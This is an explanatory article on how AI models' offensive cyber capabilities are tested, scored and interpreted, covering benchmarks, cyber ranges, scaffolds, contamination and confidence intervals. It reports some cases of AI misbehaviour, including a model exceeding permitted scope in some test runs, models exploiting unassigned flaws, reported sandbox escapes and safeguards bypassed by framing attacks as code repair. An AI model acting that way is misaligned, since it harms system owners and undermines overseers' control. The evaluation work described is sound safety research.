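# Evaluating the offensive cyber capability of AI models: authorized tests and public claims

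## What does it mean to test whether an AI model can attack computer systems?

An offensive cyber evaluation is a test of how well an AI model can find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to break in. Most of the models tested are large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which read and write text, including computer code. An evaluator sets up a target, connects the model to it, gives the model a goal and records how far it gets. The results help governments decide how urgently to warn businesses, and help AI companies decide who may use a new model and with what restrictions.

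Scores have climbed quickly. In 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In December 2026 AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network it had built, in every run they completed. How worrying such a result is depends on the details, starting with what "broken into" means.

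### From a flaw to an achieved aim

Suppose a company pays its four hundred staff through a program on a single server. The program's password-reset page has a fault that, in some unusual circumstances, lets a visitor choose a new password without proving who they are.

First, somebody notices the fault, perhaps by reading the program's code. The fault is a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that could let someone do what they have no permission to do. It might not be usable, because another check deeper in the program could still block them. To find out, they install a copy of the program on their own machine, without touching the company's systems, and work out a reliable way to get past the login. That is an exploit, a working way to use the vulnerability.

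Next, an intruder uses the exploit on the company's own server and gets in as a junior clerk. Access like this to part of a network is called a foothold. A working exploit can fail at this point, since the company may have already installed a corrected version of the program, or may keep the server where outsiders cannot reach it. A foothold is also seldom the intruder's goal. Here, the intruder wants to send the month's salaries to their own bank account. The clerk cannot approve payments, so the intruder has to get into a user account with more privileges and change the bank details. The theft can still fail if someone in finance calls an employee about the change before payday.

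A newspaper could print "AI hacks payroll system" after the discovery of the flaw, the demonstration on the copy, the break-in or the theft. After the discovery, the company has lost nothing and may not run the faulty version, whereas after the theft, four hundred people have not been paid. The professional association IEEE makes the same distinction in its definition of a vulnerability, under which a flaw does no harm until an attacker is able to exploit it and has a path to reach it.

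The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises the country on cyber defence, divides the sequence slightly differently in *Common cyber attacks* (2016). Its stages are survey (studying the target for weaknesses), delivery (getting into a position to exploit one), breach, and "affect" (doing what the attacker came to do). It has no separate stage for the demonstration on a private copy, because defenders have little reason to care about that step. The step matters a great deal in AI testing because many tests end there.

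Besides faulty code, the NCSC also counts as vulnerabilities intended features that someone can misuse and user mistakes, such as leaving a default password in place. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, collects more than a dozen official definitions, many of which cover an organisation's procedures as well as its machines. Tests of AI models mostly concern software and its configuration. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not know about when someone finds or uses it. Zero-days are valuable because no fix exists yet, and in 2016 the NCSC put the price of some at hundreds of thousands of pounds. It also noted that once a zero-day becomes public, attackers soon turn it into a reusable tool that takes little skill to operate.

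Tests cover different parts of this path. In some, the model only has to find flaws in code. A capture-the-flag task (CTF) is a self-contained security puzzle in which the model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. Success proves that the model's exploit worked against one small target. A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole multi-step attack, though some ranges leave out the beginning. In the two ranges that AISI described in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the model started with a foothold in the network.

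### What a model needs before it can attack anything

A language model only produces text, so it needs a scaffold to act on a computer system. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the cycle repeats, perhaps thousands of times. A model working in such a loop is called an agent. To attack a target, the agent also needs network access to it, and someone has to tell it to attack. AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the company Anthropic, could carry out multi-stage attacks when "explicitly directed and given network access to do so".

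The scaffold can contribute a surprising amount to a model's score. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) ran a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), on a program containing nine planted weaknesses. With a full set of purpose-built components around it, the model recovered all nine. Without the handcrafted components, it recovered none if the program had to crash for a weakness to count, or two if pointing to the right line of code was enough. The experiment was small, and the largest models probably depend less on their scaffolds. But the researchers seem right to conclude that a score should be credited to the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together, not to the model alone.

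A test's result also depends on how much effort the model is allowed. Evaluators limit this with a token budget, the amount of text a model may read and write in one attempt (a token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word). AISI expects the attack on one of its ranges to take a human expert about 20 hours. In *More compute, more capability*, it reported that no model it had tested could finish that attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded only failures and might have concluded that the models lacked the skill.

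The last condition concerns safeguards, the filters AI companies use to block harmful cyber requests. Evaluators often test with safeguards off. AISI has explained that it disables the filters, and has allowed models internet access, to measure the most a model can do. It has also said that the public does not get models in this state. Finding out whether the filters work requires a separate test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI measured the attacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and then tested its protections against misuse.

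### Capability is not risk

Capability is what a model can do when somebody directs it, often with safeguards off. Risk concerns what happens when real people can use the model against defended targets. A model that diverts the salaries in a laboratory copy of the payroll company has shown capability. Whether any actual company loses its payroll depends on who can get the model, whether its filters block the request, whether it costs thieves less than their present methods, and whether someone in finance phones to check the change.

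In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), researchers at the networking company Cisco, describe this in terms of ordinary risk assessment, which identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how much damage it will do. A capability test identifies the hazard and provides some of the information needed to estimate its frequency. The frequency also depends on whether the tool saves attackers money, lets them reach more victims at once, needs little expertise, or helps them evade defences. The damage depends on who the attackers are and what they want.

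Lukošiūtė and Swanda's best example is phishing, the sending of fraudulent emails to extract passwords or money. Researchers had shown that language models write such emails well, and ChatGPT gave the public access to one of these models in November 2022. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023. Writing the email may never have been the hard part, though Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge that criminals may simply have been slow to take up the new tool. Their figures also come from a time when models were far weaker, so their conclusion that the particular misuse they studied posed only moderate risk is a poor guide to the present, but the reasoning behind it still holds up.

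A test can overstate or understate how well a model would attack real systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges both possibilities. CTF challenges are isolated and have no active defenders, so the developer treats a strong score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that the model would help a real attacker. The developer also concedes that a better scaffold would probably have raised the score. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended network, because the ranges in its April 2026 test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

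Judgements of risk differ from test scores because they name attackers and victims, which a test on a cyber range cannot identify. In November 2026 the NCSC told Britain to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical national infrastructure within two years and named China as probably the best equipped to carry one out, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). In its annual review, under the heading *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC added that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient and let them work at greater scale.

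### Who runs the tests

Government institutes, AI developers, commercial security firms and academics all test models, and a single test may involve several of them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK’s hardest AI hacking test* (2026) reports that AISI built the December 2026 range with the security firm SpecterOps, that the NCSC reviewed the design, and that AISI had access to one of the OpenAI models before its release. OpenAI had given that model its own top rating for cyber danger, "Critical", and AISI said its results supported the rating.

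Developers have the most information about a model because they have the model itself, can test versions that are never released, and can monitor how customers use the released ones. They also have the most at stake. A high cyber score makes the product look powerful but can also bring restrictions that reduce sales, so readers cannot assume that a developer's figures are biased in a particular direction.

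AISI is part of the UK government's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and doesn't sell models. Its interest is in warning the government and the public in time. But it depends on the companies whose models it tests for access to unreleased ones, which probably gives it some reason to stay on good terms with them. Other parts of government can consider test results alongside information that no outsider has. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence for its assessments, as well as industry, academic and open sources, as it explains in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026).

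Commercial testers fall between the two. The firm Irregular, for instance, supplied the cyber tests in the Beam report and worked with AISI on *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study of token budgets. Such a firm can compare models from competing developers, but it sees only what its clients choose to show it, and its income depends on clients believing that testing is worth paying for. Academics usually have the least access and money, and work with models that anyone can obtain, but they can publish their whole method. They are tempted to favor striking results, which are easier to publish, whether those results make the models look dangerous or other people's tests look flawed.

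### The same skill on the defenders' side

The payroll company wants to know about the flaw in its password page before a thief does. New Zealand's NCSC, in *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, describes finding vulnerabilities as useful to both software developers and malicious actors. Both do the same work to find a flaw and differ only in what they do next, which makes rules hard to write. For example, in June 2026 the US government suspended two leading models under export controls. Riegler and colleagues note that the reported trigger was that users could get around the safeguards by asking a model to read a body of code and fix its flaws.

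Test results help defenders forecast the attacks they may face. If models can turn a published flaw into an exploit in hours, a company that installs security patches once a quarter can stay vulnerable for months. Peter Haigh, writing for the NCSC in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), judged that the progress of frontier models, the most capable ones, "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". Defenders can also use these models. In joint work that AISI introduced in *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, AISI and the NCSC list uses such as hardening systems, detecting and investigating intrusions, and automating the response to them.

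Defenders, unlike attackers, also have to repair the flaws they find. The UK's Government Cyber Coordination Centre ran weekly sessions in which teams used frontier models to search the government's own public code for unknown flaws. *When AI leaves the lab*, the UK Government's account of the exercise, cautions that a high benchmark score does not necessarily translate into finding and fixing real vulnerabilities.

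### Simulations, real systems and hearsay

Evidence about what models can do to computer systems comes from simulated tests, authorized tests on real systems, and public statements about tests that no outsider has seen.

CTFs and cyber ranges are simulations. The evaluator knows what is in the target, can run the same attack ten times and count the successes, and can change one condition to see what difference it makes. The drawback is that the setting is artificial, since someone chose every machine on the network.

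In a penetration test, by contrast, testers attack a real system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. The owner sets the scope, which covers the systems the testers may touch and the actions they may take. A written agreement, called the rules of engagement, records the scope, timing, limits, contacts and conditions for stopping. Defenders can use AI models in this kind of work. Over two weeks, AISI staff used a range of models to attack a staging version of the institute's own research platform, a working copy on which engineers try out changes. They found and fixed several real faults, including one that let an attacker impersonate other users. Nobody had planted that fault, and few CTFs include faults that weren't planted. But it is harder to measure models' capability on a real system, because the next model faces a different target once the owner fixes the fault, and owners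 have good reason to keep the details private.

A finding about a simulated or real target counts as a documented result if the evaluator publishes enough of the method, conditions and counts for others to judge it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) sets a similar standard for any test meant to guide policy, whose design, scoring and difficulty should be clear and ideally open to inspection.

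A secondhand claim is a statement about a test by someone who neither ran it nor saw its records. In June 2026, for example, a US senator said that an AI model had broken into classified systems. A listener cannot tell from that statement alone whether the model found a flaw or took over a network, whether the testers gave it initial access, or whether the systems were live or copies. The claim could still be accurate. People who test classified networks seldom publish their methods, so we would expect no public record whether the claim was true, exaggerated or distorted in retelling.

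## How are the test tasks built?

Evaluators test hacking skill with tasks that range from written questions to simulated company networks. The more realistic tasks cost more to build and are harder to grade automatically. Researchers usually publish their tasks as a benchmark, a fixed set that anyone can use to compare models.

### Questions about security

In the simplest tests, the model gets a question, or a few lines of code that may contain a flaw, and a program compares its reply with an answer key. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2025) gives CyberBench as an example of the question type and VulBench as an example of the code type. These tests are cheap, but the model never uses a computer. It may recognise a faulty line of code but be unable to work out how to reach that line in a running program.

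### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a CTF, the model gets a short description, some files or the address of a small server, and tools for working on them. The model must submit a flag, usually a string too long to guess, so the checker only has to compare it with the correct one.

Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks released in 2024, became the best-known collection. The UK and US government institutes used it to test models before release, and Anthropic used it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It is now mostly of historical interest because Claude Mythos Preview solved every challenge at the first attempt in Anthropic's own testing.

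CTFs leave out much of the difficulty of attacking real software. The designer puts a flaw in a small program and makes sure that exploiting it leads to the flag, so the model doesn't have to determine whether there is anything to find. In a real program, a flaw may sit among hundreds of thousands of lines of harmless code, or be impossible to exploit.

People also compete in CTFs, so models can be compared with them directly. Palisade Research entered OpenAI's GPT-5 in three live contests and reported the results in *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025). GPT-5 came 25th of 368 teams in ASIS CTF, one of the year's most highly rated events, 49th of 474 in CorCTF and 43rd of 518 in snakeCTF. The organisers had written new challenges for these events, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. It solved one cryptography challenge in 35 minutes, while the median human team that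 solved it took nearly six hours.

The comparison probably favours GPT-5 slightly. The human teams' times are measured from when the organisers published each challenge, so they include any time a team spent on other challenges or asleep. The ASIS ranking covers every team that solved at least one challenge, and some of those teams may have been beginners. People also helped GPT-5 by pasting challenges into ChatGPT and showing it the error message when a solution failed. Even so, GPT-5, which anyone could subscribe to in 2025, finished one place behind the team then ranked third in the world.

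### Known flaws in real software

When developers repair a flaw in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, both the faulty and repaired versions stay available. Benchmark builders can therefore try an attack on both. If it works on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, it almost certainly depends on that flaw.

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies this check to 1,507 past flaws from 188 projects. In the main task, the model gets a short description of the flaw and the unrepaired code, and must write an input, such as a malformed image file, that triggers the flaw. The median project has about 387,000 lines of code. The researchers build each program with extra checks that make it stop and report an error when it misuses memory. An input succeeds if it causes such an error in the old version and the repaired version runs normally.

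CyberGym covers only memory errors, mostly in C and C++ programs. Its tasks require only a crash, which is well short of a working exploit.

BountyBench contains 25 real systems and 40 flaws for which companies had paid outside researchers rewards of between $10 and $30,485. Each flaw is used for three tasks: detect, exploit and patch. One of the systems, Lunary, is a platform for AI developers that let any user delete another user's project because the code never checked who owned it. In the exploit task for this flaw, the model gets a description of the flaw and a login, and the checker tests whether the other user's project has been deleted. In the detect task, the model gets the code and logins but no description. In the patch task, it has to repair the code without breaking the program's normal functions.

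With up to three attempts, the best agents in 2025 patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 67.5%, but detected only 12.5%. Finding a flaw was much harder than exploiting one that had already been pointed out. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) introduced a larger test that runs from discovery to repair, with 920 flaws in 139 projects.

Web applications need a different check because attacks on them rarely cause a clear crash. *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) sets up 40 web applications with flaws officially rated critical and defines eight goals that count as a successful attack, such as taking the site offline, copying a secret table from its database or logging in as the administrator. A program running alongside each application checks whether any of the eight has been met. The model gets the site's address and the list of goals, and an easier version adds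 the published description of the flaw. In early 2025, the best agents exploited up to 13% of the flaws in the easier version.

Two benchmarks from May 2026 concentrate on turning a flaw into an exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where CyberGym ends. The model gets an input that already triggers the flaw and must develop it into an exploit that runs unauthorized code. The 898 tasks cover ordinary programs, V8 (the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages) and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. To succeed, the model must use the assigned flaw to capture a flag that only an attacker with that level of access could read. A second AI model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether the first one used the assigned flaw or an easier one.

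Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, object to both the pass-or-fail result and the AI judge. Their benchmark has only 41 flaws, all in V8, but it splits each attack into 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. For the harder ones, the checker sets a new random challenge that the model can meet only if it has the capability it claims. Scoring each capability shows how far a failed attack got. In the main set-up, GPT-5.5 never ran its own code, so a pass-or-fail test would have given it zero, but it triggered 27 of the 41 flaws and gained some control inside the browser engine on 13. Mythos Preview completed the attack on 18.

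The objection to the AI judge seems reasonable, though the errors are probably small. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues compared two judges with human reviewers on 58 attempts, GPT-5.5 matched the reviewers on all 58 and Claude Opus 4.6 on 56. Both times Claude differed, it gave credit for the wrong flaw. Claude was also the only judge for Mythos Preview, so that model's total of 157 successes may be slightly too high. ExploitGym is still the broader test for pass-or-fail questions about many kinds of software. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) applies machine-checked steps to the kernels of both Linux and Windows, which ExploitGym leaves out.

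### Searches for unknown flaws

A model can also search current software for zero-days. It gets the code, and perhaps a running copy, with no hint that a flaw exists. This task is close to what a professional researcher does, but it is hard to grade automatically because there is no repaired version to compare with. A program can detect a crash, but a person usually has to check whether the crash comes from a real, new flaw.

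Wang, Shi and colleagues tried this on 431 open-source projects. GPT-5 caused 56 crashes, from which they confirmed 22 distinct zero-days. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes, from which they confirmed seven. Both models found four of the same zero-days, so the total was 25.

Nobody knows how many flaws those projects contained, so the share GPT-5 found is unknown. The count also depends on which software the researchers chose and how long they ran the model. A company that announces a thousand AI-discovered flaws has shown that its model can find flaws, but its count can't be compared directly with another company's. The severity of the flaws also matters, and it is hard to judge from a crash alone.

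### Cyber ranges

Cyber ranges, such as AISI's The Last Ones, Cooling Tower and Zero Energy, test a model across a whole network. The model gets access to one or more machines and a final objective, such as reaching a protected database. It has to explore the network, collect passwords and move between machines, and may need to complete dozens of steps in the right order. The evaluator can automatically check whether the model reached the objective and any milestones along the way.

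SpecterOps, which helps AISI build ranges, says in *Enterprise-Scale Cyber Ranges for AI Evaluations* that it bases its scenarios on attacks its staff have carried out for real clients, and that each scenario has a known path to completion. The firm is selling these ranges, and its statement that current models struggle with long attack chains looks out of date after AISI's December 2026 results. But a large range tests planning and memory in a way that a single-program task cannot.

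Ranges still leave out most of what happens in a real company. A simulated network may have no employees working on it, no half-finished upgrades and no one to notice a colleague's account behaving strangely. Ranges are also expensive, so evaluators have few of them, and a model's result on one may be a poor predictor of its result on another.

### Which tests still separate the best models

Most of the older benchmarks are no longer difficult for the best models. In 2025 the best result on CyberGym's full set was 17.9%, and GPT-5 reached 22.0% on a sample of 300 tasks. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* reports 2026 scores of 81.8% for GPT-5.5, 83.8% for Mythos 5 and 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. According to *CyberEvolver* (2026), OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on 34 of the 40 tasks in the original version of CVE-Bench.

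When models crowd near the top of a test, the test can hide a large difference between them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks this caused some of the confusion over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5 at developing exploits. It pointed to ExploitBench and ExploitGym as newer tests with room to show the gap. ExploitBench has since run out of room, as the September 2026 scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* make clear:

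| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% | – | 70% |
| SEC-Bench Pro | 85.4% | 79.1% | – | – |
| SRE-Bench | 88.0% | 55.9% | – | 12.5% |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.3% | 30.4% | 22.0% |

Models have the most room to improve on ExploitGym. The ranking of the top models may already have changed, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the company found the new model better at discovering vulnerabilities.

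### Choices that change what a result means

Tests of the same type can have very different implications depending on how the evaluator sets them up. One choice is whether to plant a route through the target. A planted route guarantees that the task is possible and lets the evaluator measure progress along it but, unlike an accidental flaw, it is meant to be found.

Models don't always exploit the flaw they are assigned. In ExploitGym, Mythos Preview captured 226 flags but used the assigned flaw for only 157 of them, and GPT-5.5 captured 210 but used the assigned flaw for 120. Wang, Schiller and colleagues count only the lower figures, which makes sense for comparing models on the same problem. A company worried about break-ins should care more about the higher figures, because they include successful attacks by other routes.

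The model's starting access also affects what a result shows. CVE-Bench starts the model outside the application with little more than a web address. Many ranges instead give it a foothold inside the network, which is reasonable because real intruders often get their first access with a stolen password. A headline about such a result is misleading if it omits the foothold and describes the model as breaking into the network from outside.

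Evaluators also decide how much to tell the model. GPT-4.1 triggered 3.5% of CyberGym's flaws when it had only the code, about 9% when it also had a description, and more when researchers added the crash location and the fix. ExploitBench supplies the fix from the start, so it measures how well a model exploits a flaw that others have already found and fixed. Withholding the source code makes the task harder because the model has to work out what the compiled program does. SRE-Bench tests this skill, and it produced the widest gap in the table above, between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.

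Modern software has built-in protections, such as moving data to unpredictable places in memory, that make flaws harder to exploit. ExploitGym can switch these protections on or off. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks with the standard protections off, and on 45 of those tasks when the researchers repeated them with the protections on. GPT-5.5 fell from 120 to 21. ExploitBench keeps the browser engine's normal protections on throughout.

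Active defenders are people or programs that watch a network and respond to intruders, for example by locking an account. None of the academic benchmarks described here includes them or deducts points for raising alarms. A model can therefore try a thousand noisy approaches until one works, even though the first ten might have got it removed from a monitored network. Evaluators can penalize alarms even without live defenders, which at least rewards a model for being careful.

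Internet access is harder to get right. A human attacker can look up manuals and download tools, so a model without internet access may perform below its real ability. With access, it may find a published solution or reach systems unrelated to the test. AISI used to leave access open during its cyber tests but has since stopped, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The paper examines a CTF test in which Mythos 5 went beyond the permitted scope in nine of 43 runs. Evaluators can also be wrong about whether a model has access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which a Claude model was told it had no internet access when a configuration mistake had connected it.

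### Has the model already seen the answer?

Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. If that text included a benchmark's solutions, a model may reproduce an answer without being able to work it out, which researchers call contamination. This is a particular problem for tests built from known flaws, because security researchers often publish detailed accounts of how they exploited those flaws.

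One way to check is to compare flaws that became public before and after the model's knowledge cutoff, the date when its training text ends. Wang, Shi and colleagues did this for four models and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet triggered 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. The evidence is limited because each model had only 88 to 142 newer flaws to try. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 9.7% on older flaws to 5.6% on newer ones, which could be chance or a real effect that the sample was too small to confirm.

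A fresh test is more convincing. The live CTF contests provided one for GPT-5. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that, after GPT-6 Astra's perfect ExploitBench score, concerns about contamination led the company to build a new version from 20 more recent V8 flaws. Astra scored 39.0% on this version and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%. Memorisation may account for some of the drop from their earlier scores, but the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit. Fresh tests can also become contaminated, since the next generation of models may train on text that discusses them.

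### Can anyone solve the task?

Some tasks are impossible because a file is missing, a server fails to start or the flaw cannot be exploited under the test's conditions, and these tasks make models look weaker than they are. The surest check is for the builders to solve each task themselves. Zhu and colleagues wrote a working exploit for every flaw in CVE-Bench, which took 5 to 24 hours per flaw, including setting up the application. For BountyBench, Zhang and colleagues wrote both an exploit and a repair for each flaw and tested them automatically and by hand.

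A broken checker can also make models look stronger than they are. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of AI benchmarks in several fields, found two such faults in CVE-Bench. For one type of attack, the checker looked for a certain command in the database's log without confirming that the database had run it, which inflated scores by 32.5%. For another, the model was supposed to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the model could pass by contacting the server directly. The auditors became suspicious when agents passed that check in every trial run. Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench corrected both faults, but the 90% score from February 2026 comes from version 1.0, so it may be too high.

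Even the before-and-after check can fail if the official repair was incomplete. Wang, Shi and colleagues found 18 incomplete repairs in CyberGym after models' inputs kept crashing programs that were supposed to be fixed. They replaced those programs with versions in which the flaw was gone.

ExploitGym does not have a known solution for every task, because writing all 898 exploits by hand would take experts years. Some of the software flaws in its tasks may be impossible to exploit, so nobody knows the highest possible score. In the original experiments, all the models together solved 239 tasks. If OpenAI ran the full set, GPT-6 Astra's score of 42.4% means it solved about 380 tasks, which would mean that many of the tasks that none of the earlier models solved are possible.

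## How are the results scored, and how certain are the scores?

After running a model on a task several times, an evaluator has to turn the results into a number that others can compare. Evaluators can do this in several ways, and their choice can make the same performance look weak or alarming.

### Turning attempts into a score

The simplest measure is the success rate per attempt. If a model breaks into a test network in three of ten attempts, its success rate is 30%.

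Another common measure, pass@k, counts a task as solved if the model succeeds at least once in k attempts. If every attempt has the same chance of success, p, and no attempt affects another, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With a 30% success rate and five attempts, that is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. The 83% figure matters more when an attacker can keep trying unnoticed, and the 30% figure matters more when defenders will lock the attacker out after one failure.

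*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from AISI, uses a stricter rule: a task counts as within a model's reach only if the model solves it in at least two of five attempts, so a single lucky success is not enough. A model with a 30% success rate per attempt would meet that standard 47% of the time and would succeed in all five attempts only 0.2% of the time.

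The pass@k formula applies to a single task and can mislead when p is an average over many. A model that averages 30% across a suite might solve 30% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, in which case five attempts would solve no more tasks than one. Results that use different measures are therefore hard to compare. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model had an average success rate of 59% on a suite of full attack workflows and solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges (91%) at least once. Some of the gap may come from the second measure being more generous.

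Five attempts also use about five times the budget of one. A fairer comparison fixes the total budget and tests one long attempt against several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues made this comparison on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, splitting the budget into ten short attempts raised the average score from 66% to 72%, though Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with the split budget.

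On a cyber range, evaluators often report the average number of steps completed, which gives credit for partial progress. On AISI's 32-step range The Last Ones, an average of 16 could mean that a model completed 16 steps in every attempt, or that it took over the whole network in half its attempts and completed no steps in the rest. A company would find the second model much more worrying. The steps also differ in difficulty, so a model that completes 24 has not necessarily done three-quarters of the work.

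Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes. At $10 per attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $33 on average. Similarly, the expected time to a success is the average length of an attempt divided by the success rate.

Cost and time figures depend on whether a report gives the typical attempt or the best one. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model's median successful run on AISI's Zero Energy range took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The fastest of 12 runs took the five hours given in the headline and cost an estimated $50.

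### What ten attempts can show

A model that succeeds in three of ten attempts may not have a true success rate of 30%. It might succeed in half of a thousand attempts but have done worse in these ten by chance. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. If evaluators calculated such intervals for many tests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate for their test.

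The usual textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which lets statisticians approximate the average of a large sample with a bell curve. The approximation fails for small samples. After 12 successes in 12 attempts, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, as though the model could never fail. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compares several methods on simulated data and recommends either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. For an observed success rate p in n attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is

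(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

It gives these ranges for some results of the size that AISI reports:

| Successes | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the true success rate. A model with a true success rate of 76% would succeed in all 12 of 12 attempts about 4% of the time. Any figure calculated from the measured rate is uncertain too. For a model that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the estimated chance of at least one success in five attempts is 83%, but if the true rate lies between 11% and 60%, that chance lies between about 43% and 99%.

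GPT-5.5 solved The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, and a later version of Claude Mythos Preview solved it in six of ten, but the intervals for these two success rates overlap a great deal. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small counts, gives a p-value of about 0.37, meaning that chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time if the two models were equally good. Mythos Preview may well be better at this range, and other tests suggest that it is, but these twenty attempts can't establish it. An evaluator would need between 40 and 50 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30% and 60%.

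The score also depends on which attempts the evaluator counted. GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 11 runs that finished, which gives an interval of 74–100%. One more run, counted as a failure, would make the result 11 of 12 and the interval 65–99%. Leaving out a run that stopped because a server crashed is reasonable, but leaving out one that stopped because the model was making no progress would inflate the score.

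These intervals describe how much the result might change if the same model attacked the same range again, so they do not cover other networks. All twelve runs on Zero Energy attacked one network, with one layout and one set of weaknesses. A thousand more runs would narrow the interval to almost nothing, but a hospital or a bank would learn nothing more about its own systems. Results differ even between ranges from the same evaluator. The version of Mythos Preview that solved The Last Ones six times in ten solved AISI's other range at the time, Cooling Tower, three times in ten. To estimate performance on company networks in general, evaluators would need many ranges that vary as real networks do.

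### Measuring skill in human hours

A success rate depends on the difficulty of the tasks, so 60% on one suite may represent more skill than 80% on another. A time horizon accounts for difficulty by measuring a task's length as the time a human expert would need to complete it. The horizon is the task length at which a model achieves a stated success rate.

AISI calculates its cyber time horizon from its "narrow suite", a set of self-contained tasks in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness. It assigns each task a length by timing human experts for over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the others. It then runs each model with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and records how often the model succeeds.

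Models generally succeed less often on longer tasks, so AISI can fit a curve of success rate against task length and find the length at which the rate drops to 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. The model should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided that the tasks resemble those in the suite and the model has the same token budget. The 16 minutes is the expert's working time, not the model's, and the model can't necessarily do everything an expert can do in that time.

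Finally, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/d) in a year. In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of eight months, and its public *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave an eight-month figure. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, for the period since late 2024. The horizon grows by a factor of about 2.8 a year at the earlier estimate and about 5.9 at the revised one. The difference matters for planning, because over two years the factors are 8 and 34.

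Other researchers have made similar estimates. Peters (2025), in *Extending cyber task horizons*, found a doubling time of about five months, but the human completion times he used relied heavily on AI assistance, each model had only one attempt per task, and all the longer tasks came from CTF competitions. The firm Lyptus Research worked with ten security professionals and found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, the non-profit that developed the time-horizon method. METR measures software engineering, which overlaps with cyber skills but is broader.

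| Estimate | Success rate used | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
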